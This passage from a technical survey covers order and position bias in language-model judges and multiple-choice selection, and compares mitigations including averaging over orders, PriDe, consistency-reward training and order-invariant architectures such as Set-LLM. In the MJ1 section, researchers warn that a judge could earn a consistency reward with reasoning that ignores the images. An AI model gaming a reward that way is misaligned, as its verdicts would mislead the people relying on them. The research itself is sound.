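Networks that can read in both directions had small gaps between the two orders. Flan-T5, a family of encoder-decoder models whose encoder has no causal mask, lost only 2.3 points. Encoder-only models such as BERT had a gap of about zero, but this is weak evidence because they scored around 21% on four-option questions, which is below chance. Dream, a language model that fills in text by gradual refinement and can read in both directions within a block, is a better comparison. Its two versions scored between 77% and 80% in either order, with gaps of −0.4 and 1.5 points. FalconMamba, which has no attention but reads strictly from left to right, lost more than 18 points. The loss therefore seems to come from reading in one direction, whether or not the network uses attention.

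Ok and Lee also intervened directly on the decoder-only models:

| Passage position and change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Passage first | 69.3% |
| Passage first, options blocked from reading it | 42.5% |
| Passage last | 54.5% |
| Passage last, option vectors copied from the passage-first run | 60.5% |
| Passage last, options repeated after it | 62.8% |

Blocking attention from the options to the passage lowered accuracy by 26.8 points, much more than moving the passage to the end did, so the block must also do other damage. On one set of science questions, Qwen2.5-3B scored 93% with the passage last but only 24.5%, about chance level, with the block. Repeating the options after the passage gives better evidence because it leaves the network unchanged. The second copy can attend to the passage, and accuracy rose by 8.2 points, more than half of what was lost by moving the passage to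 the end.

Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the gap from 14.7 to 7.5 points. The reasoning comes after the whole prompt, so its tokens can use both the passage and the options. But accuracy in both orders was lower than without reasoning, partly because the researchers scored the answers differently. The smaller gap therefore doesn't show that reasoning helped these models. The result is clearer for Gemini 3 Flash, where reasoning raised accuracy from 87.4% to 92.9% with the passage first and from 75.5% to 90.9% with it last, reducing the gap from 11.8 points to 2.0.

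The mask alone does not explain why moving the passage to the end lowered accuracy by 22.4 points when the right answer was A but only 9.9 when it was D. Ok and Lee suggest that D suffers less because it is closest to the passage, but the mask also prevents D's tokens from attending to the passage. A tendency to choose the letter D when the model has little other information could produce the same pattern.

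Similarly, when a prompt contains two candidate answers, only the second answer's vectors can use information from the other answer. Placing the question and the grading criteria before both answers lets both use them, but doesn't remove this asymmetry.

### From influence to preference

A token can strongly influence the last vector without making the model favour the item it belongs to. An answer with a lot of influence can lose because its mistakes have more effect on the verdict. If the prompt asks which answer is worse, the same influence should have the opposite effect on which answer the model chooses.

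A small change to the threshold model of slot bias shows how this could work. Let q₁ and q₂ be how far each answer lies above or below some standard, and suppose the judge gives the first answer more weight, choosing it if

1.2 q₁ > q₂.

Extra weight on the first answer can favour the first slot when both answers are good and the second slot when both are bad. Suppose the weight multiplies the first answer's score by 1.2. If two good answers score 5 and 5.5, the first slot wins in both orders, since 6 is more than 5.5 and 6.6 is more than 5. If two bad answers score −5 and −5.5, the second slot wins in both orders, because the weight makes the first score more negative. *Fragile Preferences* found this pattern in three models with résumés. Extra weight on the first answer may be the cause, but the study did not measure influence inside the models.

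Unequal weight could explain why one judge favours different slots on different material, but not why judges favour different slots on the same material. In *The Format is the Filter* (2026), three judges compared the same 500 candidates with a fixed opponent in both orders. DeepSeek and Qwen favoured the second slot, and Nemotron favoured the first more strongly. When both slots held the same answer, DeepSeek and Qwen declared a tie at least 95% of the time, but Nemotron did so only 42.3% of the time and otherwise mostly favoured the first slot. With four candidates, DeepSeek picked the last one in 44.6% of prompts and Nemotron picked the first in 67.5%, compared with 25% by chance.

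Other tests show the same variety. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test, judges on average chose the first slot in both orders for 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot in both orders for 4.2%. In *PerSo* (2026), where models judge attempts at persuasion, 12 of 15 models were close to balanced, while Gemma-27B and two versions of DeepSeek chose the second option 60% to 65.5% of the time. When judging speech recordings in *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), Qwen2.5-Omni favoured the first recording and SpeechJudge favoured the second.

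Mistral Large 3 leaned towards the second of two near-identical stories, so it is another exception to any general rule that judges favour the first. *WARP* (2026) describes a bias towards the first answer in five judges, including this one, but its evidence is how often swapping the answers led to a tie, which doesn't show which slot the judge had favoured.

### What must come from training

An untrained network already has a U-shaped influence profile, but it has not learned to distinguish better answers from worse ones or to associate a better answer with the label "1". Its random weights might favour either label, and a different set might favour the other. Training has to link the vectors to the verdict, so a consistent bias towards one position must depend partly on training, even if the architecture makes some biases easier to learn.

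Wu and colleagues showed this in small networks. Each network read eight labelled items, then a new item, and had to give the label of the earlier item that matched it. When the match was equally likely to be at any position in training, networks with a causal mask were more accurate when the match came early, and this bias grew with more layers. It came from the architecture. When the match was always first or last in training, networks with a positional encoding became more accurate at both ends than in the middle. Without a positional encoding, networks with a causal mask could learn only the bias towards the start. Training data can therefore create a bias towards the end that the mask alone would not produce.

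Large language models show signs of the same effect, although nobody controlled their training data to test for it. In *PRIMEAPE*, the judges' average lean towards the first slot was more than twice as strong in English, Norwegian and Spanish as in Hindi, Yoruba and French, although the causal mask is the same in every language. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) tested four recent models on choices between two possible improvements to an AI system. Gemma4-31B and GPT-5.6-Terra were almost insensitive to order, while Qwen3.8-27B and Claude-Sonnet-5 changed the winner on nearly half of the decisive pairs. Gemma and Qwen are both decoder-only families, so a causal mask does not force a model to flip often. Norman and colleagues found a position bias of only 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, far below that of Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models differ in size and other details as well as in training, so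 the comparisons can't isolate the effect of training.

Researchers can get closer to the cause by changing parts of a trained network and observing the result. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, studied attention sinks, the heavy attention that many models give to the first token. In 40-token prompts, tokens in the second half gave the first token about 56% of their attention on average. If they had spread their attention evenly, it would have received between 2.5% and 5%, so most of this was learned. Removing the query bias, a set of learned numbers, cut the share to 25%. Giving the first token the second token's positional encoding cut it to under 2%, but erasing the first token's content made no difference.

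The sink therefore depends on the token's position, not its content. Models that lack some of these components also have sinks, so they must produce them in other ways. The first token of a judging prompt usually belongs to the instructions, so attention to it does not directly favour the first answer.

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about judges, from interventions on 41 open-weight models. Each attention layer contains several heads, which compute attention separately and can learn different patterns. Switching off the heads most involved in position bias reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, while switching off random heads reduced it by about 3%. The correction reduced the bias by 51% on data not used to develop it. The mask applies equally to every head, so it cannot alone explain why a few heads account for so much of the bias.

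Copying internal vectors from one run into another first changed the verdict reliably at 58% of the network's depth in the median judge, but the verdict became readable from the vectors only at about 91%. Components with high scores on a common attribution method often had little effect when removed, and the correlation between the scores and the effects of removal was only 0.31. High attention to an item is therefore weak evidence that the attention caused the verdict.

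These experiments locate part of the bias in trained judges but do not show how it arose. To find out, researchers could train copies of the same model on comparisons that differ only in how often the better answer comes first, then test whether the same heads develop the opposite bias.

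## Averaging, correcting and training for consistency

A developer can reduce order effects without knowing which attention heads cause them. Asking about the same items in several orders and combining the answers doesn't change the model, but it takes extra calls. Adjusting the output probabilities or always listing the items in a standard order takes less computation, but each removes only part of the order effect. A developer can also train the model to answer consistently across orders.

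### Averaging over every order

Let f(x) be the model's output for the list x, expressed by item instead of by slot, such as the probability that it chooses X. Symmetrisation replaces f with its average over all n! orders of the n items:

F(x) = (1/n!) Σ_σ f(σx),

where σ runs over every rearrangement. To check that F is invariant, rearrange the list by π first:

F(πx) = (1/n!) Σ_σ f(σπx).

As σ runs over all the rearrangements, σπ equals each rearrangement τ exactly once, when σ = τπ⁻¹. The two sums therefore have the same terms, so F(πx) = F(x).

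The earlier hypothetical model picks X with probability 0.9 when X comes first and 0.2 when it comes second, so its average is 0.55 in either order. If the averages tie, the developer must break the tie using the items themselves, because a rule such as "take the first" would make the result depend on order again.

In network design, averaging over orders goes back to Janossy pooling, a 2018 method that builds a network for sets by averaging a sequence network's output over all orders of the input.

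### Better probabilities, but not always better choices

Averaging also has a guarantee about quality. Let ℓ(p, y) be the loss for predicting p when the right answer is y, and suppose ℓ is convex in p. By Jensen's inequality, the loss of an average prediction is then at most the average of the losses:

ℓ(F(x), y) ≤ (1/n!) Σ_σ ℓ(f(σx), y).

Suppose also that the right answer does not depend on the order, and that every order of the same items is equally likely to arrive. Each term on the right then has the same expected value as ℓ(f(x), y), so

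E ℓ(F(x), y) ≤ E ℓ(f(x), y).

Log loss, −ln p for the probability p given to the right answer, is convex. If X is right in the example above, the judge's loss is 0.105 in one order and 1.609 in the other, which averages 0.857. The loss of the averaged prediction is 0.598.

Whether averaging helps depends on the assumption about the inputs. If a test always listed the right answer first, the judge's loss would be 0.105, and averaging would raise it to 0.598. The loss would rise because the judge's bias towards the first answer happens to favour the right answer on such a test, and averaging removes that bias.

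The guarantee does not cover majority votes, because a vote produces a choice that is either right or wrong, and no convex loss applies. Suppose a model picks the right item in 40% of the orders on every question, and the same wrong item in the other 60%. It is right 40% of the time with a random order, but always wrong with a majority vote over all orders. If the percentages were reversed, the vote would always be right. Picking the item with the highest average probability can lower accuracy in the same way. If the right one of two items gets a probability of 0.55 in one order and 0.10 in the other, the model is right half the time with a random order, but the average is 0.325, so averaging makes it pick the wrong item.

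In practice, averaging over option orders usually raises accuracy. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, asked two small models 1,200 four-option questions and averaged each option's probability over four rotations of the option order. Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 54.8% for Qwen3-0.6B and from 67.4% to 71.2% for Qwen3-1.7B. A standard measure of the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy also fell, from 18 points to 3 for the smaller model and from 24 to 8 for the larger one.

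### What rotations leave out

Averaging over all orders soon requires too many model calls as lists grow. Averaging over rotations requires only one call per option, but it gives a weaker kind of invariance. The rotations of ABC (ABC, BCA and CAB) have no order in common with those of ACB (ACB, CBA and BAC). An average over rotations therefore stays the same if the user rotates the list, but it can change if the user swaps two items.

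Rotating a list puts every item in every slot once, so a fixed bonus for each slot adds the same amount to every item's average, but effects between neighbours do not cancel. Suppose A is an obviously bad answer that makes whatever follows it look better. In the three rotations of ABC, B comes directly after A twice and C never does. In the rotations of ACB, C comes directly after A twice and B never does, so the two sets of averages can favour different items.

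Khan and colleagues measured this remainder by comparing the average over four rotations with the average over the rotations of the reversed list. The chosen option differed on 19.3% of questions for the smaller model and 15.3% for the larger one, compared with 41.6% and 27.7% when they used a single order from each set. Averaging log probabilities usually left slightly fewer changes than averaging probabilities. A majority vote left slightly more in the one case reported in detail. Accuracy was about the same with all three methods.

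Drawing orders at random avoids favouring any particular set of orders. Even a single random shuffle makes the model invariant in distribution, since every order is then equally likely, whatever the list's original order. The shuffle turns the order effect into noise but does not make an individual verdict more reliable. Averaging over k independent shuffles gives an unbiased estimate of F with variance s²/k, where s² is the variance of the model's output between orders. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many calls.

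### Two orders for two items

Two calls cover both orders of a pair. A common rule is to declare a tie when the two verdicts disagree. This makes the result order-invariant, but it turns every flip into a tie. Qwen 3 8B has a flip rate of 18.9% on MT-Bench, so the rule would leave nearly a fifth of the pairs undecided. A developer with access to the model's probabilities could settle most of these by averaging the probabilities over both orders.

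Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, settle such pairs with more calls. Their baseline queries the model 12 times in each order and takes the majority verdict. Their adaptive method queries it once in each order, stops if the verdicts agree, and otherwise repeats both orders until one item leads or it reaches 24 calls. Across three unnamed models and five datasets, the adaptive method used 81% fewer calls than the baseline, or about 4.6 per pair, with similar accuracy.

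The method relies on at least one of the two orders giving a stable verdict. For all but 0.7% to 6.3% of pairs, this held in all 12 of 12 repeated calls. If X always wins in one order, a single win for X in the other order puts it ahead for good. Vardasbi and colleagues suggest that the stable order is the one in which the model's preference and its slot bias favour the same item. They used a temperature of 0.1, which allows little randomness and so makes stability more likely. With sampling switched off, repeated calls would usually return the same two verdicts and the tie would remain.

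### An order and its reverse

The reversal product applies the two-call idea to longer lists. The model answers the question with the options in one order and again with them reversed, and the chosen answer is the option whose two probabilities have the largest product. Multiplying probabilities adds their logarithms, so each option gets the bonuses of both its own slot and the mirrored one. With four options, slot A mirrors D and B mirrors C.

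*One Bias Score, Two Factors* shows that averaging over an order and its reverse cancels some biases completely and misses others. Reversing four options pairs A with D and B with C. If A to D get bonuses of 3, 1, −1 and −3, each pair adds up to zero and the bias cancels. If the bonuses are 1, −1, −1 and 1, the outer pair adds up to 2 and the inner pair to −2, so a preference for the outer letters remains. In four-option tests, about half of the models' letter preference, measured by its standard deviation, remained on average. With three items, the middle one stays in place when the order is reversed, so the method would not remove a preference for the middle résumé like the one GPT-4o-mini showed.

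### Dividing out the letter prior

PriDe, which Zheng, Zhou and colleagues proposed in their study of multiple-choice selectors, estimates a model's preference for each letter and removes it. It assumes that the probability of letter i under rotation s is

Pₛ(i) = b(i) q(o) / Zₛ,

where b(i) is the letter's prior, q(o) is the strength of the option o shown there, and Zₛ makes the probabilities add up to one. Over K rotations, every option appears at every letter once. The product of Pₛ(i) over the rotations is therefore b(i)ᴷ times a factor that is the same for all letters, and its K-th root is proportional to b(i).

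The algorithm has four steps:

1. Ask a small sample of the questions, such as 5%, in all K rotations.
2. For each sampled question, take the geometric mean of each letter's probability over the rotations, and scale the means to add up to one.
3. Average these priors over the sample.
4. Ask every other question once, divide each letter's probability by its prior, and pick the letter with the largest result.

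Suppose the prior is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for each of the other letters, and the model's probabilities on one question are 0.36, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.14. Dividing each probability by its prior gives 0.9, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.7, so the answer changes from A to B. PriDe needs no answer key. With four options and a 5% sample, it takes about 1.15 calls per question, compared with 2 for the reversal product.

If the assumption held exactly, dividing out the prior would make the answers agree under every rotation. In practice the flip rate hardly changes. Ok and colleagues did not determine how much of this is due to errors in the estimated prior and how much is due to letter preferences that differ between questions.

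### Correction against aggregation

Ok and colleagues applied both methods to the same predictions, on benchmarks with at least three options.

| Method | Questions that stopped flipping | Questions that started flipping | Typical change in skew | Accuracy gap between best and worst letter | Change in accuracy | Change in stable wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 16.7 points | – | – |
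| PriDe | 3.5% | 2.7% | −32% | 9.6 points | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Reversal product | 15.9% | 0.9% | −24% | 8.2 points | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
| PriDe, then reversal product | 16.7% | 1.0% | −37% | 5.3 points | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

PriDe mainly lowered the skew and the reversal product mainly lowered the flip rate, which are the two factors in the pooling identity. Both methods reduced RStd from 6.4 to 3.6 points, so RStd does not distinguish them.

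The difference matters for leaderboards. Without correction, 15.4% of model pairs changed places on a benchmark between rotations. PriDe left this figure at 15.4%, and the reversal product lowered it to 10.6%. Applying PriDe before the reversal product narrowed the accuracy gap between letters further but did not make the rankings more stable.

About 39% of the questions that stopped flipping under the reversal product settled on a wrong option. In nine out of ten of these cases, the model had already chosen that option more often than any other across its queries, so combining the orders amplified the most common answer, as a majority vote does. In about two-fifths of these cases, the model had been wrong under every rotation. In the others, the method replaced answers that had sometimes been right with one that was always wrong. Accuracy still rose overall because more questions settled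 on the right option.

### Extra orders or more precise weights

People who run a model on their own computer can save memory by storing its weights in fewer bits. Khan and colleagues asked whether, if the computer reads a fixed amount of weight data, it is better to use higher precision or to run the model on more orders. They counted the data read in one pass at 16 bits as 1 unit. A pass at b bits reads (b + 0.25)/16 units, where the extra quarter-bit stores scaling factors, and K orders require K times as much.

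| Budget | Best choice | Accuracy, 0.6B | Accuracy, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 bits, one order | 35.1% | 61.8% |
| 0.4 | 6 bits, one order | 51.2% | 68.3% |
| 0.8 | 6 bits, two orders | 53.6% | 70.6% |
| 1.2 | 6 bits, three orders | 54.9% | 71.4% |
| 1.6 | 6 bits, four orders | 55.9% | 72.0% |

Averaging two orders at 6 bits took less compute than one pass at 16 bits and was more accurate, by 4.1 and 3.2 points for the two models. Averaging two orders at 4 bits took about as much compute as one pass at 8 bits but was less accurate, by 8.3 and 2.1 points. At 3 bits both models were close to guessing, and averaging could not recover the information lost to rounding.

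The results come from simulating the simplest rounding method on two very small models, so the thresholds will probably differ for other models. The measure of resource use also assumes that the computer rereads the weights for every order. If it processes the orders together, it reads the weights once, and extra orders use far fewer resources.

### Sorting the items first

Sorting the items into a canonical order removes every flip with a single call. Before building the prompt, the program sorts the items by a property of the items themselves, for example alphabetically by their text. If s(x) is the sorted list, then s(πx) = s(x) for every rearrangement π, so f(s(πx)) = f(s(x)). The model receives the same prompt for every rearrangement, so it must choose the same item, apart from sampling noise.

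The slot bias remains. If an employer sorts résumés by surname and uses a judge that favours the first slot, Adams has an advantage over Young in every comparison. In the earlier threshold-model example, the alphabetically earlier candidate would win 65% of comparisons. In 15% of comparisons, the weaker candidate would win because of the first-slot bonus.

With a random order, the judge would make just as many wrong decisions, but they would favour both candidates equally. Sorting makes them all favour the same candidate, and a swap test on the whole system doesn't reveal them because it finds no flips. An order-invariant system can therefore still be unfair. Averaging over every order is also invariant, but it gives each item an equal turn in every slot.

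Sorting by a hash, a scrambled number computed from the text, would remove the link between position and surname. However, an item with a low hash would still come early in every list, and an author who knew the rule could reword an answer until its hash gave it a good position. Computing the hash from the question and the item together would vary an item's position between questions and spread the advantage over many comparisons, but each comparison would still depend on an arbitrary number.

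### The order of a scoring rubric

A judge that scores one answer at a time can still be sensitive to the order of other lists in its prompt. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026), judges chose from a list of scores from 1 to 5, each with a description, as in a multiple-choice question. Over a balanced set of orders, a judge with no position bias would choose each place in the list 20% of the time. When grading summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last place 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first place, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%.

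The balanced set consisted of the five rotations of the list and the five rotations of its reverse, so each score appeared twice in each position. Xu and colleagues compared the average score over these ten orders with the average over ten repeats of the usual order. Across six judges and two sets of human ratings, the balanced average agreed significantly better with the human ratings in 8 of 12 cases, and the usual-order average was significantly better in none. The gains were mostly among strongly biased judges. For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation with human ratings rose by 0.075 on stories and 0.083 on summaries. For the nearly unbiased GPT-OSS-120B, it rose by about 0.02 on each, and only the gain on summaries was significant.

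The improvement may come from finer scores as well as from removing bias. The judges ran at temperature 0, where ten repeats of one order give nearly the same score. Ten different orders can produce an average such as 3.4, which separates answers more finely than a whole number. Exact balance mattered little, since ten random orders did about as well as balanced ones in 10 of the 12 cases. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the gain from ten, and five gave about 85%.

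Changing the order of the rubric changed which answer ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts. This matters when a developer uses the scores to select training data, even if the scores' overall correlation with human ratings barely changes. When a judge rated several criteria in one prompt, such as fluency and relevance, the order of the criteria also affected the scores.

### Rewarding the same verdict in both orders

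All these methods are applied when the judge is used. Training could instead teach a judge to give consistent verdicts with a single call. Researchers have mostly done this with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several replies to a prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained Llama models on 22,000 synthetic pairs in which one answer was better by design. The basic reward was 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. The consistency reward was 1 only if the model's verdicts were correct in both orders. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model on JudgeBench and on PPE Correctness, a larger set of pairs with checkable answers.

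| Version | PPE: right in both orders | PPE: flips or ties | JudgeBench: right in both orders | JudgeBench: flips or ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.2% | 44.1% | 32.3% | 37.4% |
| Basic reward, one order per pair | 38.3% | 36.7% | 36.6% | 32.9% |
| Basic reward, both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% | 42.0% | 27.7% |
| Consistency reward | 43.9% | 28.7% | 45.4% | 26.0% |
| Trained to score answers separately | 53.8% | 9.4% | 57.7% | 8.0% |

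On PPE, training on both orders did not reduce flips compared with training on one. Rewarding the two verdicts jointly reduced flips by 8.1 points, although accuracy in each order separately did not improve. The share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose by 4.8 points. The share that were neither flips nor right in both orders rose by the other 3.3 points, from 24.1% to 27.4%, mostly because more verdicts were consistently wrong. This split is close to the one for the reversal product. On JudgeBench, which has only 350 pairs, flips fell by just 1.7 points, or about six pairs.

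The judge that scored each answer separately did best. The order of the answers cannot change its verdict, so its last figure counts ties instead of flips. Whitehouse and colleagues trained it on the same pairs, rewarding it when it gave the better answer the higher score. At 70 billion parameters it lost its advantage on JudgeBench, where both kinds of judge were right on 60.0% of pairs. The separate scorer tied on 16.6% of pairs, and the pairwise judge flipped on 20.6%.

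*MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) extended the consistency reward to a judge of images and text. After the judge had described the images and checked the answers' claims, a program swapped the two answers throughout the prompt and this reasoning. The judge then rewrote only its final evaluation and scores, and earned the reward if it still preferred the same answer in its new position. Before the researchers added this reward, the judge chose answer A about twice as often as B, although each was correct equally often. Afterwards it chose A and B almost equally often, but this alone does not show how often its verdicts still changed when the answers were swapped. The researchers also warn that a model could earn the reward with reasoning that stays consistent after the swap but ignores the images.

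### Rewarding agreement among many orders

For longer lists, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, trained models on five orders of each four-option question (the four rotations and the reverse of the original). They compared each reply's reward with the average over all five orders. Ordinary GRPO compares replies only within one order, so it never compares a success in a favourable order with a failure in another.

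Leaving out small terms for length and format, the reward is

r = r_acc + λ r_con.

The accuracy term r_acc is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. For multiple-choice questions, the consistency term r_con is +1 if the reply matches the most common choice over all orders and samples, and −1 otherwise. With λ = 1, the value used in the main tests, a right answer in the majority scores 2 and a wrong answer in the minority scores −2. When the majority is wrong, a right answer and the majority answer both score 0, so the reward does not favour the right one. If λ were 2, the wrong majority answer would score 1 and a right answer would score −1. The J1 reward avoids this problem because it gives nothing for agreement on a wrong verdict.

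The headline gains come partly from having the model reason before it answers. Llama-3.1-8B's consistency on MT-Bench rose from 25.2% to 88.0%, but the first figure is for direct answers and the second for answers after step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning in both cases, consistency rose from 68.2% to 88.0% on MT-Bench and from 48.5% to 58.3% on JudgeBench. Ordinary GRPO, which does not compare orders, reached 80.6% and 56.1%, so most of the improvement did not depend on that comparison. After training, the largest model tested, Qwen3-32B, still changed its verdict on about a quarter of JudgeBench pairs.

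Further tests on the trained Llama model varied the answers' letters and positions separately. In training, the letters had always stayed in their usual order while the answers moved, so an answer that changed position also changed letter. On PreferenceBench, another set of answer pairs, the model's verdicts were 87.2% consistent under the same change, but only 66.9% consistent when the answers swapped positions and kept their letters, and 62.8% when they swapped letters and kept their positions. On JudgeBench, however, swapping only the letters changed the fewest verdicts. The model had become more consistent under the rearrangement used in training, but on some material this did not carry over to other changes that should have mattered just as little.

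## Networks built not to see the order

Training for consistency makes flips rarer, but the model's design still allows them. Some other networks are designed to give the same output for every order of the items, whatever weights they learn. The simplest computes a code for each item and adds the codes together.

### A sum over the items

Deep Sets, the 2017 design by Zaheer and colleagues, computes

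f(X) = ρ(Σ φ(x)),

where the sum runs over the items x in the set X. A network φ turns each item into a vector without reference to the others. A second network ρ turns the total of these vectors into the output. A total is the same in any order, so f is invariant.

The total can still contain everything about the set. For two numbers a and b, let φ(x) = (x, x²), so that the total consists of s = a + b and q = a² + b². Since (a − b)² = 2q − s², the two numbers are

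(s + √(2q − s²))/2 and (s − √(2q − s²))/2.

If s = 8 and q = 34, the square root is 2 and the numbers are 5 and 3. The total determines the set {3, 5} but not which number came first. ρ can use the total to compute any function of the set, such as the larger number.

For M numbers, the sums of their first M powers play the same role, so a code of M numbers is enough. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2019), in *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets*, proved that if φ and ρ are continuous, as they are in ordinary neural networks, a shorter code is not enough for some continuous invariant functions, such as the maximum.

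If ρ can compute a set's largest number from its total, then two sets with the same total must have the same largest number. Replacing that number in both sets with one smaller than all the rest changes both totals by the same amount, so the totals are still equal and the second-largest numbers must match too. Repeating this shows that the two sets are identical, so different sets always have different totals. But any continuous function that turns M freely varying numbers into fewer than M must give some different inputs the same output.

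Without the continuity requirement, one number would be enough to encode a set of items from a countable collection, such as all possible texts. A program could number the texts and let φ give text k the value 4⁻ᵏ. The base-4 digits of the total would then show which texts are in the set. But text 1,000 would change only the thousandth digit, which is far beyond the precision of any practical network.

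The limit also applies to approximation. *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues, 2021), from the same group, shows that if the code is even one dimension too short, the network's worst error on some functions is no smaller than if it always answered 0. The limit is for networks that must handle every continuous function, so a particular task may need a much shorter code. The average of M numbers, for instance, needs only their sum. For N items that are each a vector of D numbers, *Universal Representation of Permutation-Invariant Functions on Vectors and Tensors* (2023) gives a code of 2DN numbers that works on a dense subset of inputs, meaning one that comes arbitrarily close to every input.

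### Pooling with attention

Deep Sets can be hard to train when the answer depends on how items combine. The 2021 paper gives the example of rating a set of ingredients. Garlic and vanilla may each be fine alone but clash together. Because φ processes one ingredient at a time, ρ has to detect the clash from the total of φ's outputs.

One alternative applies a network to every ordered group of k items and averages the results. With k = 1 this is Deep Sets, and with k equal to the number of items it is the average over every order. Attention resembles the case k = 2, because it compares items in pairs. For ten items, the average has 10 terms with k = 1, 90 with k = 2 and more than 3.6 million with k = 10.

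The Set Transformer (Lee et al., 2019) uses attention without a causal mask or positional encoding. Its layers update each item's vector using all the others. To produce a single output, the network then takes a weighted average of these vectors, with weights set by attention from a learned vector. In Deep Sets, an item adds the same vector to the total whatever else is in the set, but with attention both its vector and its weight can depend on the other items, so the network can represent a clash between items before combining them.

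The Set Transformer treats each item as a single vector, but an answer or option is a text whose word order matters. A language model that reads a list of texts therefore has to ignore the order of the texts while keeping the order of the words within each one.

### Set-LLM in four steps

Set-LLM, by Egressy and Stühmer, converts an existing decoder-only model in four steps:

1. Remove the usual positional encoding.
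2. Remove the causal mask from the prompt, so that all its tokens can read one another. The reply still runs from left to right.
3. Number the tokens again, starting every option from the same number.
4. Stop the tokens of one option from reading those of another.

The first two steps make the model ignore all word order, and the third restores the order within each text. If the options start at position 6, the first token of every option has position 6 and the second has position 7. The text after the options starts at a position that depends only on their total length, so reordering the options doesn't change it.

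The fourth step is needed because the third leaves some different prompts indistinguishable. Suppose one person's opinions are "Paris is great" and "London is awful", and another's are "Paris is awful" and "London is great". "Paris" and "London" share one position, and "great" and "awful" share another. If every token can read every other, the network receives the same tokens at the same positions for both people, so it can't determine which city either person prefers. With the fourth step, "great" can read only "Paris" of the two cities in the first case, and only "London" in the second.

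The finished model is invariant for much the same reason that attention without a mask or positional encoding is equivariant. A token's position number depends only on its place within its own option, so reordering whole options doesn't change it. Reordering also doesn't change which tokens each token can attend to. Every layer therefore computes the same vector for each token, whatever the order of the options. The tokens after the list stay in place, so the vector that produces the reply is also the same in every order.

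The options must not have numbers or letters, since these would reintroduce the order. The model therefore has to reply with the text of its chosen option.

Egressy and Stühmer fine-tuned ordinary and Set-LLM versions of five models on each of four multiple-choice benchmarks. They measured average accuracy over the possible orders and the share of questions that a model got right in every order they tried. The two figures are equal for Set-LLM. The table shows the results on ARC-Challenge.

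| Base model | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: right in every order | Ordinary: majority vote over all orders | Set-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 56.3% | 26.9% | 60.2% | 65.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 83.5% | 64.3% | 85.6% | 83.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.6% | 21.9% | 57.2% | 59.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.2% | 53.1% | 76.4% | 75.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0% | 64.5% | 85.3% | 84.1% |

Across all four benchmarks, Set-LLM beat the ordinary model's average in 18 of 20 cases and the majority vote in 16. On ARC-Challenge, the majority vote beat Set-LLM for three of the five models, but it required 24 calls per question. With Gemma 2B, the whole test took 8,621 seconds with the majority vote and 365 with Set-LLM.

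Not all of the gain in accuracy comes from invariance. With Gemma 2B, letting the prompt's tokens attend to each other in both directions, with ordinary positions, raised average accuracy from 56.3% to 61.3%, but that version was still order-sensitive and got only 34.5% of questions right in every order. The fourth step mattered a great deal for accuracy, since the model without it reached only 56.5%.

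Before fine-tuning on the benchmarks, both versions in the table were trained on about 10,000 general instructions, which helped Set-LLM more than the ordinary model. Without this stage, the ordinary Gemma 2B scored 55.2% and the Set-LLM version 57.8%, a lead of 2.6 points instead of 8.7. The tests cover only multiple-choice questions, although unreliable LLM judges partly motivated the design.

### Changing a trained model without retraining

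*Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) had already applied shared starting positions and blocked attention to trained models. Its method, Set-Based Prompting, keeps the causal mask within each option and in the rest of the prompt. The method guarantees the same output for every order of the options and needs no training. It also takes slightly less computation than an ordinary call because it removes some of the connections between tokens.

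The effect on accuracy varied by model. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, the modified model's accuracy was usually between the share of questions that the unmodified model got right in both of two orders and the share it got right in at least one. This is a lenient test, because a modified model could pass it and still be less accurate than the unmodified model was on average. In a test using all 24 orders of the MMLU answer options, the modified Llama 2 models did about as well as the unmodified versions did in a typical order, or better, but the modified Llama 3 did about as badly as the unmodified version did in its worst order.

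McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest that accuracy can fall because the model processes each option without information from the others, because it does less computation, or because the altered input is unlike anything in its training data. Fine-tuning can address the last problem. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, trained a model on prompts altered in this way, which significantly improved its accuracy on MMLU and on two benchmarks it had not trained on.

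PINE, from *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), also works on trained models but lets the items attend to one another. In every layer, it first computes each document's attention to each of the others without positional information. Then, for each document, it assigns that document the last position and places the others before it, with the most relevant one nearest.

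If document D₁ attends more to D₂ than to D₃, for example, the order for D₁'s tokens is D₃, D₂, D₁. The tokens of D₂ and those after the list may use different orders. These orders depend only on the documents' contents, so the output is the same however the user lists the documents. Because the documents occupy different positions, PINE also avoids the confusion between Paris and London without blocking attention.

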